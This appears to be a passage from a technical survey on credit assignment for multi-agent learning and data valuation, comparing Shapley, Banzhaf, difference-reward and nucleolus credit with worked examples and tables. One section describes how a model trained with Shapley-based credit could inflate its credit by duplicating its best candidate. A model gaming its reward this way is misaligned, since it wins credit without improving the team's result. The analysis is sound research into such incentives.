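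The argument fails if the trainer removes absent players instead, because the first term is then the reward of a smaller team. For any coalition that leaves out a teammate, there are games where an action helps that coalition but hurts the full team. A weighted average that includes such a coalition rewards the harmful action if the coalition gains enough from it. Shapley credit has this problem because an agent that raises its credit also raises the game's potential, which depends on the rewards of smaller teams as well as the full team's. Only the contribution to the full team, v(N) − v(N without i), is aligned in every game, because its first term is the reward the team actually earns.

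### To pass or to shoot

Suppose agent 1 has the ball and can pass or shoot, while agent 2 can run forward or stay back. Each chooses with even odds, without seeing the other's choice. The reward is the chance of scoring, in per cent:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 runs | Agent 2 stays back | Agent 2 is off the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoots | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Passing earns 40 on average and shooting earns 30, so agent 1's average credit should be 10 higher for passing. Assume agent 2 can't score without agent 1. The next table gives the actual difference in credit under both kinds of absence. The last column gives the number of episodes agent 1 must average before the noise in its update is as small as the signal. This column assumes that absent players' actions are redrawn and that the trainer knows the coalition values.

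| Agent 1's credit | Difference if absent players are removed | Difference if they are redrawn | Episodes needed if redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the empty coalition | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −10 | +10 | 2.25 |
| Contribution to agent 2 | +10 | +10 | 9 |

When absence means removal, agent 1 learns to shoot under Shapley credit, because half of the credit comes from a pitch without agent 2. It learns to pass under all three rules when absence means redrawing. Using the team's reward with an ordinary baseline would take 34 episodes.

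Redrawn credit isn't aligned in the strict sense, which compares actions while holding teammates' actions fixed. For example, when agent 2 stays back, shooting is better than passing, but the contribution to the empty coalition still favours passing. A policy gradient, however, only requires the credit to be right on average.

A reference policy falls between the two. If absent players follow a policy under which agent 2 runs with probability q, Shapley credit favours passing only when q is above 1/6, and the contribution to the empty coalition favours it only when q is above 1/3. Clamping agent 2 to staying back sets q to 0, so both wrongly fail to favour passing. A reference policy that was accurate at the start of training can become misleading as the agents learn.

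### Agents that act in turn

The derivation doesn't apply to agents that respond to one another. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the steps that made a language-model agent fail, points out that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter.

Suppose the first step is irrelevant and the second fails half the time. After a failed run, redrawing the first step and rerunning the second lowers the chance of failure from 1 to ½. But keeping the original first step and rerunning only the second would also lower it to ½, so the first step's apparent effect comes from comparing a rerun with the recorded outcome.

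C3 avoids this by comparing reruns with other reruns. On average, its credit for a message is the expected reward after the message minus the expected reward before it. This credit gives the correct gradient for agents that act in turn, but averaging over arbitrary sets of steps may not. In the earlier two-step problem, the φ-values gave the second action only three-quarters of its gradient.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among steps. When two steps are equally to blame for a failure, it gives each half. That is a reasonable explanation of the failure, but it doesn't identify a better choice at either step.

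### Situations that never come up

Deleting an agent can put its teammates in situations they never meet in training. Chen and colleagues prove that if a later agent reads the deleted agent's message word for word, deletion changes what it reads by an amount that extra reruns can't reduce. The change is at least the probability that the deleted agent would have written something other than the blank that replaces its message. The resulting bias can be as large as the change's effect on the reward.

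However, the bias is the same for every message the agent could have sent, so it acts like a baseline and doesn't affect the average gradient. Li and colleagues make the corresponding argument for CCPO, where the solver's solo attempt is independent of what the first model wrote. Deleting one agent at a time can still distort comparisons between agents.

The Shapley value lacks this protection because it also counts what an agent's message contributes to teams where *other* agents are missing. In those teams, the distortion can depend on the message. For example, a terse plan may be the best choice if another agent will fill in the details, but the worst if that agent's reply is blank.

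Learned coalition values have a similar weakness. Shapley Q-value replaces absent agents' actions with zeros, and the environment never returns a reward for the resulting team. The conditional values that Beechey and colleagues use for missing input features don't need placeholders.

Some coalitions can't run at all, such as a team without the orchestrator that assigns its work. A common solution is to give them a value of zero, but Lu and colleagues point out that this conflates doing a task well with keeping the system running. The zero values also explain some of the agreement between credit rules. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition, the correlation between single removal and the Shapley value fell by 0.113 on average among the remaining agents.

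*Who Deserves the Reward?* sets its planner's credit without deleting the planner. The planner gets a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero, so it isn't penalised for using a worker that made the result worse.

### The cost of rerunning a team

Counterfactuals can take a long time to compute, even in simple simulations. With five agents in the apple game, Heuillet and colleagues needed about ten hours on a desktop processor to sample 1,000 marginal contributions per agent. The resulting credits applied to one set of policies, so a trainer would need new ones whenever the policies changed.

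Language models are slower to run, but they can restart from the middle of a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' two-agent team, C3 generates 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight independent runs of the team. In the experiments with longer answers, C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

That advantage shrinks in longer conversations. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this growth in computation as C3's main limitation. If the trainer tries four alternatives for every message and continues each one four times, without sharing any reruns, a chain of two agents needs 24 new messages per problem and a chain of ten needs 760.

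The extra runs may also reveal little. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the first agent's alternatives in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise was about twice as large in the longer chain, but the correlation was lower mainly because that chain's first agent only reads the problem for the others, and its alternatives led to nearly the same expected reward.

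A method that takes less compute is to have a language model predict what would have happened without an agent. Lu and colleagues found that on a planning benchmark these predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team without that agent failed. Stronger models weren't consistently more accurate.

### Coalition values from a single run

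Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by reading the coalition values from one recorded conversation:

1. A grader lists the points that earned marks in the final answer.
2. A language model traces each point back through the statements that support it.
3. The method works out which sets of agents were enough to support each point, and drops any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
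4. The value of a coalition is the total marks for the points it can support by itself.
5. Each agent gets its Shapley value in this game.

In their medical example, a diagnosis is worth 10 marks and a prescription 20. Agents A and B together support the diagnosis, and so does agent C alone. The prescription needs A, B and D. The credits are:

| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
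| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

A test of the method used 50 medical questions and three agents. The method needed 13.7 model calls per question, compared with 95.9 for scoring every coalition and 54.8 for single removals. Its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.81 with the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.58 for single removals. But the agents answered separately, so removing one couldn't change what the others wrote. Reading coalition values from a record is easiest in that setting.

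In four workflows where agents did respond to one another, the credits still had an average correlation of 0.81 with the loss from removing each agent. Jiang and colleagues also checked 160 of the support links by removing the supporting statements and rerunning the receiving agent. For 149 of the links, the supported statement usually disappeared. Different language models drew very different links from the same conversations, but they ranked the agents similarly.

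The value v(S) can vary even when the answers are fixed. When the grader marked the same text three times at its most deterministic setting, its marks differed on about 5 per cent of the criteria for the full team, and on 22 per cent for at least one coalition. The main comparison leaves out the criteria on which the marks differed.

Jiang and colleagues present these credits as explanations, but using them as training signals would be risky. The recorded conversation doesn't show what D would have written if A had said nothing, or whether A could have said something better. The method also treats absence as removal. Agent C gets a credit of 6.67 for a diagnosis that A and B already support, so training on it would encourage C to repeat what its teammates can work out.

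### Splitting and copying players

Credit also depends on how contributors are divided into players, as it did for duplicated input features. Suppose a team earns 1 only if A and B both take part, so each gets ½. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider what happens if A splits into two players and the team needs all three. Each player gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3, although the work is the same. If A splits into k players, its total is k/(k + 1).

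Copying a player can have a similar effect. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give an example with three players. One of them adds 3 by itself, an average of 2 when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. An identical copy of this player adds nothing once the original is present, but including it changes the weights on 3, 2 and 1 from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the pair's combined value to 7/3.

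The three rules respond very differently:

| Rule | A as one player | A split in two | A split in three | Player without a copy | Player and copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2 | 7/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss if removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The order of arrival explains the Shapley results. When every piece is necessary, the last one to arrive gets the credit, and a player with more pieces is more likely to own it. When a player is copied, the first copy to arrive gets the credit, and the first of two copies tends to arrive earlier than a single player would. Arriving earlier raises the player's credit if returns diminish, meaning that contributions shrink as the team grows. Han and colleagues prove that, under diminishing returns, adding a copy never lowers a player's total Shapley credit.

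Both papers are mainly about sellers of training data who might use false names to get paid more. An agent in training usually can't add players, but it can learn to fill the available places with copies. Suppose a model trained with ShapE-GRPO has written two candidates, rated 5 and 4, and has one more to write. A copy of the best candidate would get 5.5 in credit and a new idea rated 4 would get 4, although neither would raise the set's reward above 5.

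Burnat and Davidson group near-identical contributions into one player before calculating credit. In their tests, sellers who submitted duplicates earned 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping by similarity can't detect a seller who splits distinct material among several names.

Splitting a player into pieces doesn't change the average update if the pieces choose independently and the trainer redraws absent players' actions from their current policies. The derivation holds for any number of players, so each piece gets the team's gradient for its own parameters on average. Copies that always act alike aren't independent. Redrawing one copy's action without the other's would create combinations that never occur, so the trainer has to treat the copies as one player.

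## Whether the other three axioms help a learner

Difference rewards and the Banzhaf value also satisfy null player, symmetry and additivity. These three axioms are therefore no reason to prefer Shapley credit to its main alternatives, but every good training signal might still need to satisfy them.

The policy gradient has a version of each of these three axioms. It is zero for an agent whose actions never affect the reward, it is the same for two interchangeable agents with the same policy, and the gradient for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their gradients. Any credit that gives the right gradient therefore satisfies the three axioms on average, apart from a baseline. The axioms are stricter because they apply to every game.

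### Null player

Suppose agent 1 earns the team a reward of 1 by pressing a button, and M other agents have buttons that do nothing. Each agent presses with probability ½ and receives as credit the team's reward minus its average, ½. This violates the null player axiom, because the M other agents get +½ or −½ without contributing anything.

The gradient is still correct. With one logistic parameter per agent, agent 1's update is always +¼. An agent with a dead button gets +¼ or −¼ with equal probability, so its average update is zero, as it should be.

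Giving credit to agents with dead buttons adds noise to training. If the agents have separate policies, those with dead buttons drift at random, which does no harm unless their buttons start to matter later. If all the agents share one parameter, their updates add up to ¼ on average, with a variance of M/16, so the trainer has to average M episodes before the noise is as small as the signal. Giving the agents with dead buttons zero credit would remove the noise completely.

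However, the axiom only covers players who add nothing to every coalition, and it leaves everyone else's credit unrestricted. Consider a rule that gives null players zero and everybody else the whole team reward. Two teammates each work half the time and add 1 to the team reward when they do, while agent 1 lowers it by 0.3 if it works. If absence means idling, agent 1 is a null player when it idles and gets 0, but it gets 0.7 on average when it works, so it learns to work, which hurts the team. Giving every agent the ordinary team reward violates the axiom, but agent 1 then gets an average of 1 for idling and 0.7 for working, so it learns to idle.

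### Symmetry and separate roles

Symmetry looks like a problem when identical agents have to do different things. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same group.

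Equal credit doesn't prevent the taxis from specialising. If one taxi alone would earn 1, each taxi's Shapley value is 1 when they choose different groups and ½ when they choose the same one. The taxis get equal credit in every episode, but each learns by comparing its own credit for different choices. If taxi 2 goes to work with probability q, taxi 1 gets 1 − q/2 on average for going to work and ½ + q/2 for going home. Taxi 1 therefore learns to go home if q is even slightly above ½, and the taxis end up with separate roles.

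A shared policy does prevent this. If both taxis must go to work with the same probability, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that when a shared policy is locally optimal, no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy alone. In between 36 and 60 per cent of the random-payoff games they tested, two or more agents could improve on the best shared policy by making small, different changes together. This never happened in coordination games, where everyone should choose the same action.

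The loss from sharing can be much larger. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which n agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn a reward of 1 only if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy is for each agent to toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.2 per cent for ten agents. The success rate is this low because the example fixes which agents belong to each half. If any even split counted, the same policy would succeed about 25 per cent of the time with ten agents. A shared network can also produce separate roles if its input identifies the agent.

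SHAQ goes beyond symmetry by giving all agents equal credit when they act optimally, whatever their roles. Wang and colleagues note that interchangeable agents should have equal values, but that agents can also have equal values without being interchangeable. Equal values at the optimum don't stop the agents from choosing well, because each one only compares its own actions. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the prediction of equal credit on two predators that caught a prey together and reported credits of 4.29 and 4.06. But these predators were doing the same job, so ordinary symmetry would also have made their credits equal. In StarCraft, VDN's credits were less equal than SHAQ's, yet VDN did well on most maps in the earlier comparisons.

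### Credit in a fixed order

A trainer can drop symmetry and still get the right gradient. Kuba and colleagues show that the agents' marginal contributions, taken in any single order, add up to the team's advantage if the trainer redraws absent agents' actions from their current policies.

In the football example, if the trainer knows the coalition values, each agent must average this many episodes before the noise in its update is as small as the signal:

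| Credit rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 first, then agent 2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Agent 2 first, then agent 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 2.25 | 0.09 |

The agent that comes second gets the noise from the other agent's choice. Agent 1 has the weaker signal, so putting it first works better than averaging the two orders. The opposite order is much worse, so a trainer who doesn't know which signal is weaker might prefer the average.

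Kuba and colleagues use a fixed order mainly to update agents one after another. In their example, two agents draw numbers from bell curves with means of −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. Agent 1 alone can increase the expected reward by raising its mean, and agent 2 alone can do so by lowering its mean. If both move by 1 at the same time, the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If agent 2 waits for agent 1 to move, it raises its mean instead, and the expected reward increases to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues prove that such sequential updates never lower the expected reward, in any order, as long as each agent keeps its step within a limit. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) continues this work.

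When actions follow one another in time, replacing them in a fixed order can correct a fault in Shapley credit. In the earlier two-step problem, counterfactual replay gave the second action only three-quarters of its gradient. If the trainer always replaces the second action first and then the first action as well, the second action's credit is R − m₁ and the first action's is m₁ − m, where m₁ is the average reward after the first action and m is the overall average. These are the ordinary advantages, which still add up to R − m and give each action its full gradient. The quarter was lost because symmetry requires averaging over both orders.

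### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* defines a player's credit as a weighted average of its marginal contributions over all orders. Each order π has a weight w(π), and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Equal weights give the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives the player's marginal contribution in that order.

Frye, Feige and Rowat say that these are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and null player, but that is true only if we also rule out negative weights. With two players, for example, a weight of 2 on one order and −1 on the other satisfies the same three axioms.

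Asymmetric Shapley values were designed for explanations in which causes come before their effects. In a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, sex had a fairly small Shapley value. It had the largest asymmetric value when sex, age, race and native country were placed before features such as occupation and marital status.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) reports several cases in which dropping symmetry leads to counter-intuitive credit. Suppose two agents each set a switch at random, and a lamp is on when the switches match. If agent 1 comes first in the ordering, it gets no credit and agent 2 gets all of it. This is an odd explanation of why the lamp is on but a sensible training signal, because agent 1 can't change the odds of the lamp being on while agent 2 chooses at random.

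*cc-Shapley* found that asymmetric values treat indirect effects inconsistently, depending on whether a feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature. This isn't a problem for a learner, whose actions come before their results. *shapr* (2025), a software package for computing Shapley values, requires the user to specify at least part of the causal order. In training, time provides the order of successive actions, but not of simultaneous ones.

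### Additivity and averages

Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, in their textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), call additivity mathematically convenient but find it hard to justify, because how players behave in the sum of two games may have little to do with how they would behave in either game alone.

That is a reasonable objection when people bargain over a payoff. A trainer has a different reason to want additivity, which is that rewards vary between episodes and the trainer has to estimate credit from samples. Together with scaling, additivity makes the credit for an average game equal to the average credit:

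φ((v₁ + … + v_K)/K) = (φ(v₁) + … + φ(v_K))/K.

Without additivity, the credit can depend on whether the trainer averages before or after applying the rule. For example, a rule could split the reward equally among all players that aren't null. Suppose agent 1 earns 3 by itself in half of the episodes, and agent 2 earns 1 by itself in the other half. Crediting each episode separately gives them averages of 1.5 and 0.5. But if the trainer applies the rule to average coalition values learned by a critic, the game is worth 2 and neither agent is null, so each gets 1. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and difference rewards give 1.5 and 0.5 either way.

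GRPO's credit isn't additive, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. By additivity, doubling every reward should double the credit, but under GRPO the credit stays the same. This can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a model chooses between two styles of answer, X and Y, on two kinds of prompt, and half of each group uses each style:

| | Prompt 1 (60% of prompts) | Prompt 2 (40% of prompts) | Average |
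|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reward for Y | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Credit for X, mean subtracted | +0.5 | −5 | −1.7 |
| Credit for X under GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

If the model can't tell the prompts apart, it should learn Y. With GRPO, it learns X instead, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward difference of 10 count no more than a difference of 1. GRPO also subtracts the mean, which is harmless.

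Violating additivity in this way changes the objective. When rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 when p is ½ and about 10 when p is 0.01. As a result, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. This gives more weight to very hard prompts, which a trainer may want, but it gives the same extra weight to very easy ones.

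### Young's monotonicity

Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity isn't needed to single out the Shapley value. His theorem uses efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition. Monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's credit must be at least as large too. These three requirements imply the null player axiom, because a null player makes the same contributions as in a game where every coalition earns 0, and in that game efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0.

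Monotonicity ensures that an agent never loses credit by switching to an action that helps every coalition at least as much, but many choices involve a trade-off between coalitions. In the earlier choice between A, which worked well only with agent 2, and B, which worked well alone, neither action is better for every coalition, so monotonicity allows the Shapley value to favour B although the team earns more with A. Difference rewards and the Banzhaf value are also monotonic, so Young's theorem still relies on efficiency to exclude them.

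### Axioms for blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to divide blame when a team performs below its best. They define Δ_S as the most the team could gain if the agents in S changed their policies and the others didn't. The total blame available is Δ, the gap between the team's actual return and the best possible return.

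Their list includes efficiency, symmetry, null player (under the name "invariance") and Young's monotonicity. *Validity* requires only that total blame doesn't exceed Δ. *Rationality* requires that no group gets more blame than Δ_S. The most relevant addition for training is *performance monotonicity*. If an agent changes its policy while its teammates keep theirs, and the team does at least as well, the agent's blame must not rise. This is close to alignment, with blame in place of credit.

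The Shapley value fails this test. In an example from *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 2 or one chooses 2 and the other 0, and 0.9 otherwise. Agent 2 chooses 0 throughout:

| Agent 1's action | Team reward | Shapley blame | Possible gain by each agent alone | Average participation |
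|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 and 0 | 1.1 and 0 | 0.73 and 0 |

When agent 1 switches from 0 to 1, the team does better, but agent 1's Shapley blame rises from 1 to 1.1. Agent 2 could have fixed the first situation by itself but can do nothing about the second, so agent 1 now takes all the blame.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use this example to prove that no method satisfies efficiency, symmetry, null player and performance monotonicity together. The impossibility doesn't depend on symmetry, as in the earlier conflict between efficiency, null player and alignment. The other three properties require each agent's blame to be at least 1.1 when both choose 0, for a total of at least 2.2, but only 2 is available.

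Their alternative, *average participation*, divides each group's Δ_S equally among its members who matter to at least one group, then averages over all non-empty groups. It never assigns too much blame in total, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity that compares only situations in which the same agents matter.

They also tested whether the methods reward an agent for understanding its partner. One agent steered through a grid, and a second could override it for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first agent, and that model could be right or wrong. The second agent got the least blame when its model was right if blame was assigned by average participation or by the gain each agent could have made alone, but not if it was assigned by the Shapley or Banzhaf values.

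Assigning blame by possible gain alone can also fail. In another test, the result could improve only if at least two of the four agents changed their actions together, and this method assigned no blame to any of them.

### Nucleolus credit

*Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Shapley value with the *nucleolus*. A coalition's *excess* is what it could earn by itself minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. If the core isn't empty, the nucleolus is in it.

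In the three-player game with pairs worth 90, 80 and 70 and a total of 120, the nucleolus is 50, 40 and 30. Every pair then receives exactly what it could earn alone, whereas the Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 together less than the 90 they could earn. In this game, the nucleolus also matches each player's difference reward.

The nucleolus isn't additive, which makes it awkward to estimate from samples. In a second game, players 1 and 2 earn 90 together and player 3 adds nothing, so the nucleolus is 45, 45 and 0. If half the episodes follow each game, player 3's credit averages 15, but the nucleolus of the average game gives player 3 only 7.5.

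Li and colleagues want agents to form small, stable groups that each handle part of a task. Their method learns coalition values and adds a term for the largest excess, so it covers only the first step in defining the nucleolus. The objective as printed also adds this excess to the reward, when it should be subtracted as a penalty. The term's weight shrinks whenever the excess is positive.

It still performed well. On StarCraft's "8m vs 9m" map, it won about 80 per cent of battles, compared with about 50 for VDN, 40 for QMIX and 20 for SHAQ. On "corridor", it won over 90 per cent, while VDN won nearly 80 and SHAQ never passed 20. In a game with eight predators and four prey, it learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance. VDN's strong result on "corridor" suggests that neither Shapley nor nucleolus credit is necessary there.

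### Axioms for open teams

Wang and colleagues (2026) study teams with changing members and turn efficiency, symmetry and linearity into rules for learning each agent's value. Symmetry is useful here because a network that doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered can apply what it learned from one teammate to another.

More surprisingly, they connect linearity to TD(λ), a standard method that estimates the value of a situation by mixing returns measured over one step, two steps and so on. For a team of n agents, they match each of the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games with a number of steps, so a team of three uses up to 7 steps and a team of five up to 31. They justify the match by arguing that variance grows with both the size of a coalition and the number of steps.

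But a return over three steps contains no information about what a particular coalition would earn. All the matched quantities equal the whole team's value (the paper's own Proposition 4.1), so the method averages several estimates of one number. This averaging can help learning without dividing credit any better. In tests, 2ⁿ − 1 was a good number of steps but not always the best. In the two largest scenarios it exceeded the length of an episode, so they capped it at that length, and the version with linearity and symmetry but not efficiency became identical to the algorithm they started from.

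Wang and colleagues claim that enforcing efficiency, symmetry and linearity makes each agent's value its Shapley value. They leave out null player because they think the unanimity games already guarantee it. But the equal split satisfies the three enforced axioms but not null player. It also satisfies the learning equations, which constrain only the sum of the agents' values.

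## Credit for training examples

The examples in a training set also produce one result together, the accuracy of the model trained on them. Data valuation assigns each example credit for that result. People use the credit to decide which examples to train a model on and how much to pay whoever supplied them. Choosing examples only requires ranking them, while paying suppliers requires dividing money, so data valuation is a good test of whether the efficiency axiom helps a learner.

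### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat each training example as a player. The coalition value v(S) is the test score of a model trained only on the examples in S, and an example's Shapley value in this game is its *Data Shapley* value. Calculating it exactly would require training a model on every possible subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by adding examples in random orders and retraining after each addition. They stop once the score is close to that of the full training set, because later examples barely change it.

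In three data sets, inspecting the examples with the lowest Shapley values first found mislabelled ones sooner than using leave-one-out credit, which is the score lost when one example is removed (also called the difference reward). On two of the three models, leave-one-out credit did about as well as inspecting examples at random. For predicting cancer from patient records, removing the patients with the lowest Shapley values from the training data made the model more accurate.

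Ghorbani and Zou justify Data Shapley with the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms, and say that these determine the credit up to a constant multiple. The three axioms don't determine it, because leave-one-out credit, which Ghorbani and Zou reject as inequitable, also satisfies them.

### Semivalues

Someone who wants to discard the worst tenth of a data set needs to know which examples are worst, and doubling every score doesn't change that. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, therefore drop efficiency and keep the other axioms. The rules that remain are called *semivalues*:

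φᵢ = Σ pₖ × Δᵢ(k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1.

Here Δᵢ(k) is example i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of k other examples. The weights pₖ are usually taken to be non-negative, and they add up to 1. (The null player axiom has to be slightly stronger for this: a player who adds c to every coalition gets c.) With four examples, the weights are:

| Semivalue | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
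|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Beta(4,1) | 20/35 | 10/35 | 4/35 | 1/35 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so most of its weight falls on medium-sized coalitions, which are the most numerous. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives up symmetry rather than efficiency, so that some data can have priority over the rest.

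The rescaling argument shows that a ranking doesn't need the efficiency axiom, but it would take evidence to show that any other weights rank the data better.

### More weight on small coalitions

Kwon and Zou present evidence that an example's contribution is easiest to detect in a small training set. They mislabelled a tenth of the examples in sets of 200. Correctly labelled and mislabelled examples contributed clearly different amounts to small subsets, but the difference was too small to detect in subsets of more than about 150 examples. The Shapley value still gives those large subsets a quarter of its weight.

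Their family of semivalues, Beta(α, β), includes the Shapley value as Beta(1,1) and can shift weight towards small coalitions. With 200 examples, the weighted average coalition size is about 12 for Beta(16,1) and about 100 for the Shapley value. They tested the rules on 15 data sets with logistic regression, a simple classifier. The first column below gives the average F1 score for finding mislabelled examples, which is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The second gives the average accuracy of models trained on a quarter of the data, chosen with probabilities based on the credits.

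| Credit rule | Finding errors (F1) | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

Shapley did slightly better than the others at one task, removing bad examples one at a time from the full data set. Kwon and Zou attribute this to the weight it gives large coalitions, which matter more when most of the data remains. So the best weights depend on the task, as they did for pass@k.

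### Two rankings of the same data

The Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank three examples alike, so it takes at least four for them to disagree. Suppose models trained on examples A, B, C and D beat guessing by this many percentage points:

| Training set | Score |
|---|---|
| A alone | 20 |
| B alone | 4 |
| C or D alone | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and one of C, D | 24 |
| B and one of C, D | 34 |
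| C and D | 20 |
| A, B and one of C, D | 38 |
| C, D and one of A, B | 36 |
| All four | 40 |

The average contributions and the credits are then:

| Example | Joining none | Joining one | Joining two | Joining three | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 12.5 | 12.75 |
| B | 4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 4 | 10.5 | 13.75 |
| C | 10 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| D | 10 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2 | 8.5 | 9.75 |

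Shapley ranks A first because A is much better alone, while Banzhaf ranks B first because B is better when combined with other examples. A trainer who can keep only one example should follow Shapley, since A alone scores 20 and B alone scores 4. If the trainer already has C and wants one more example, they should follow Banzhaf and add B. Both rankings have A and B as the top two, but that pair scores 30, while B and C would score 34.

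### Data Banzhaf and noisy training

The case for Banzhaf weights is that they rank training examples more consistently from one run to the next. Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same data can give a different score each time. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, trained networks on a set of images with five different random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.04 for Shapley values, about zero for leave-one-out, and 0.86 for Banzhaf values.

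With the four examples, an error of one point in the score for A alone changes the Shapley gap between A and B by 1/3 of a point and the Banzhaf gap by 1/4. With 20 examples, the same error changes the Shapley gap by 1/19 and the Banzhaf gap by 1/262,144. The difference arises because Shapley gives the one coalition containing only A as much weight as all the coalitions of ten examples combined.

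Wang and Jia turn this into a *safety margin*. For two examples whose average effects differ by at least τ at every coalition size, the margin is the smallest error in the coalition scores that could reverse their order. The size of the error is the square root of the summed squared errors across all coalitions. With 20 examples, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf. Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf.

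However, the theorem assumes a difference of at least τ at every coalition size, and Kwon and Zou found that differences shrink as coalitions grow. Banzhaf weights concentrate on coalitions of about half the data, so they remove noise but may also lose some of the signal.

Wang and Jia compared Banzhaf and Shapley credits on 13 data sets, using neural networks. When they used the credits to set how often training should draw each example, Banzhaf beat Shapley on 12 data sets and tied on the other, with an average lead of just under one percentage point. Shapley did worse than equal weights on four. The results for finding mislabelled examples were less clear. Banzhaf had the higher F1 score on eight data sets and Shapley on four, but Shapley had the higher average, 0.35 compared with 0.33.

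Banzhaf values also take less computation to estimate. An example's estimated credit is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of the sets that don't, so every trained model can be used to update the credit of every example. This cuts the number of models needed by a factor of about n, the number of training examples, compared with estimating each example's credit separately.

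### When selection does no better than chance

Both rules missed the best pair among the four examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this can happen with any data. In the worst case, someone who knows only the Shapley values can do no better than a coin toss at saying which of two training sets is better. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the same kind of limit for explanations. A game has 2ⁿ − 1 values but only n credits, so very different games can have the same credits.

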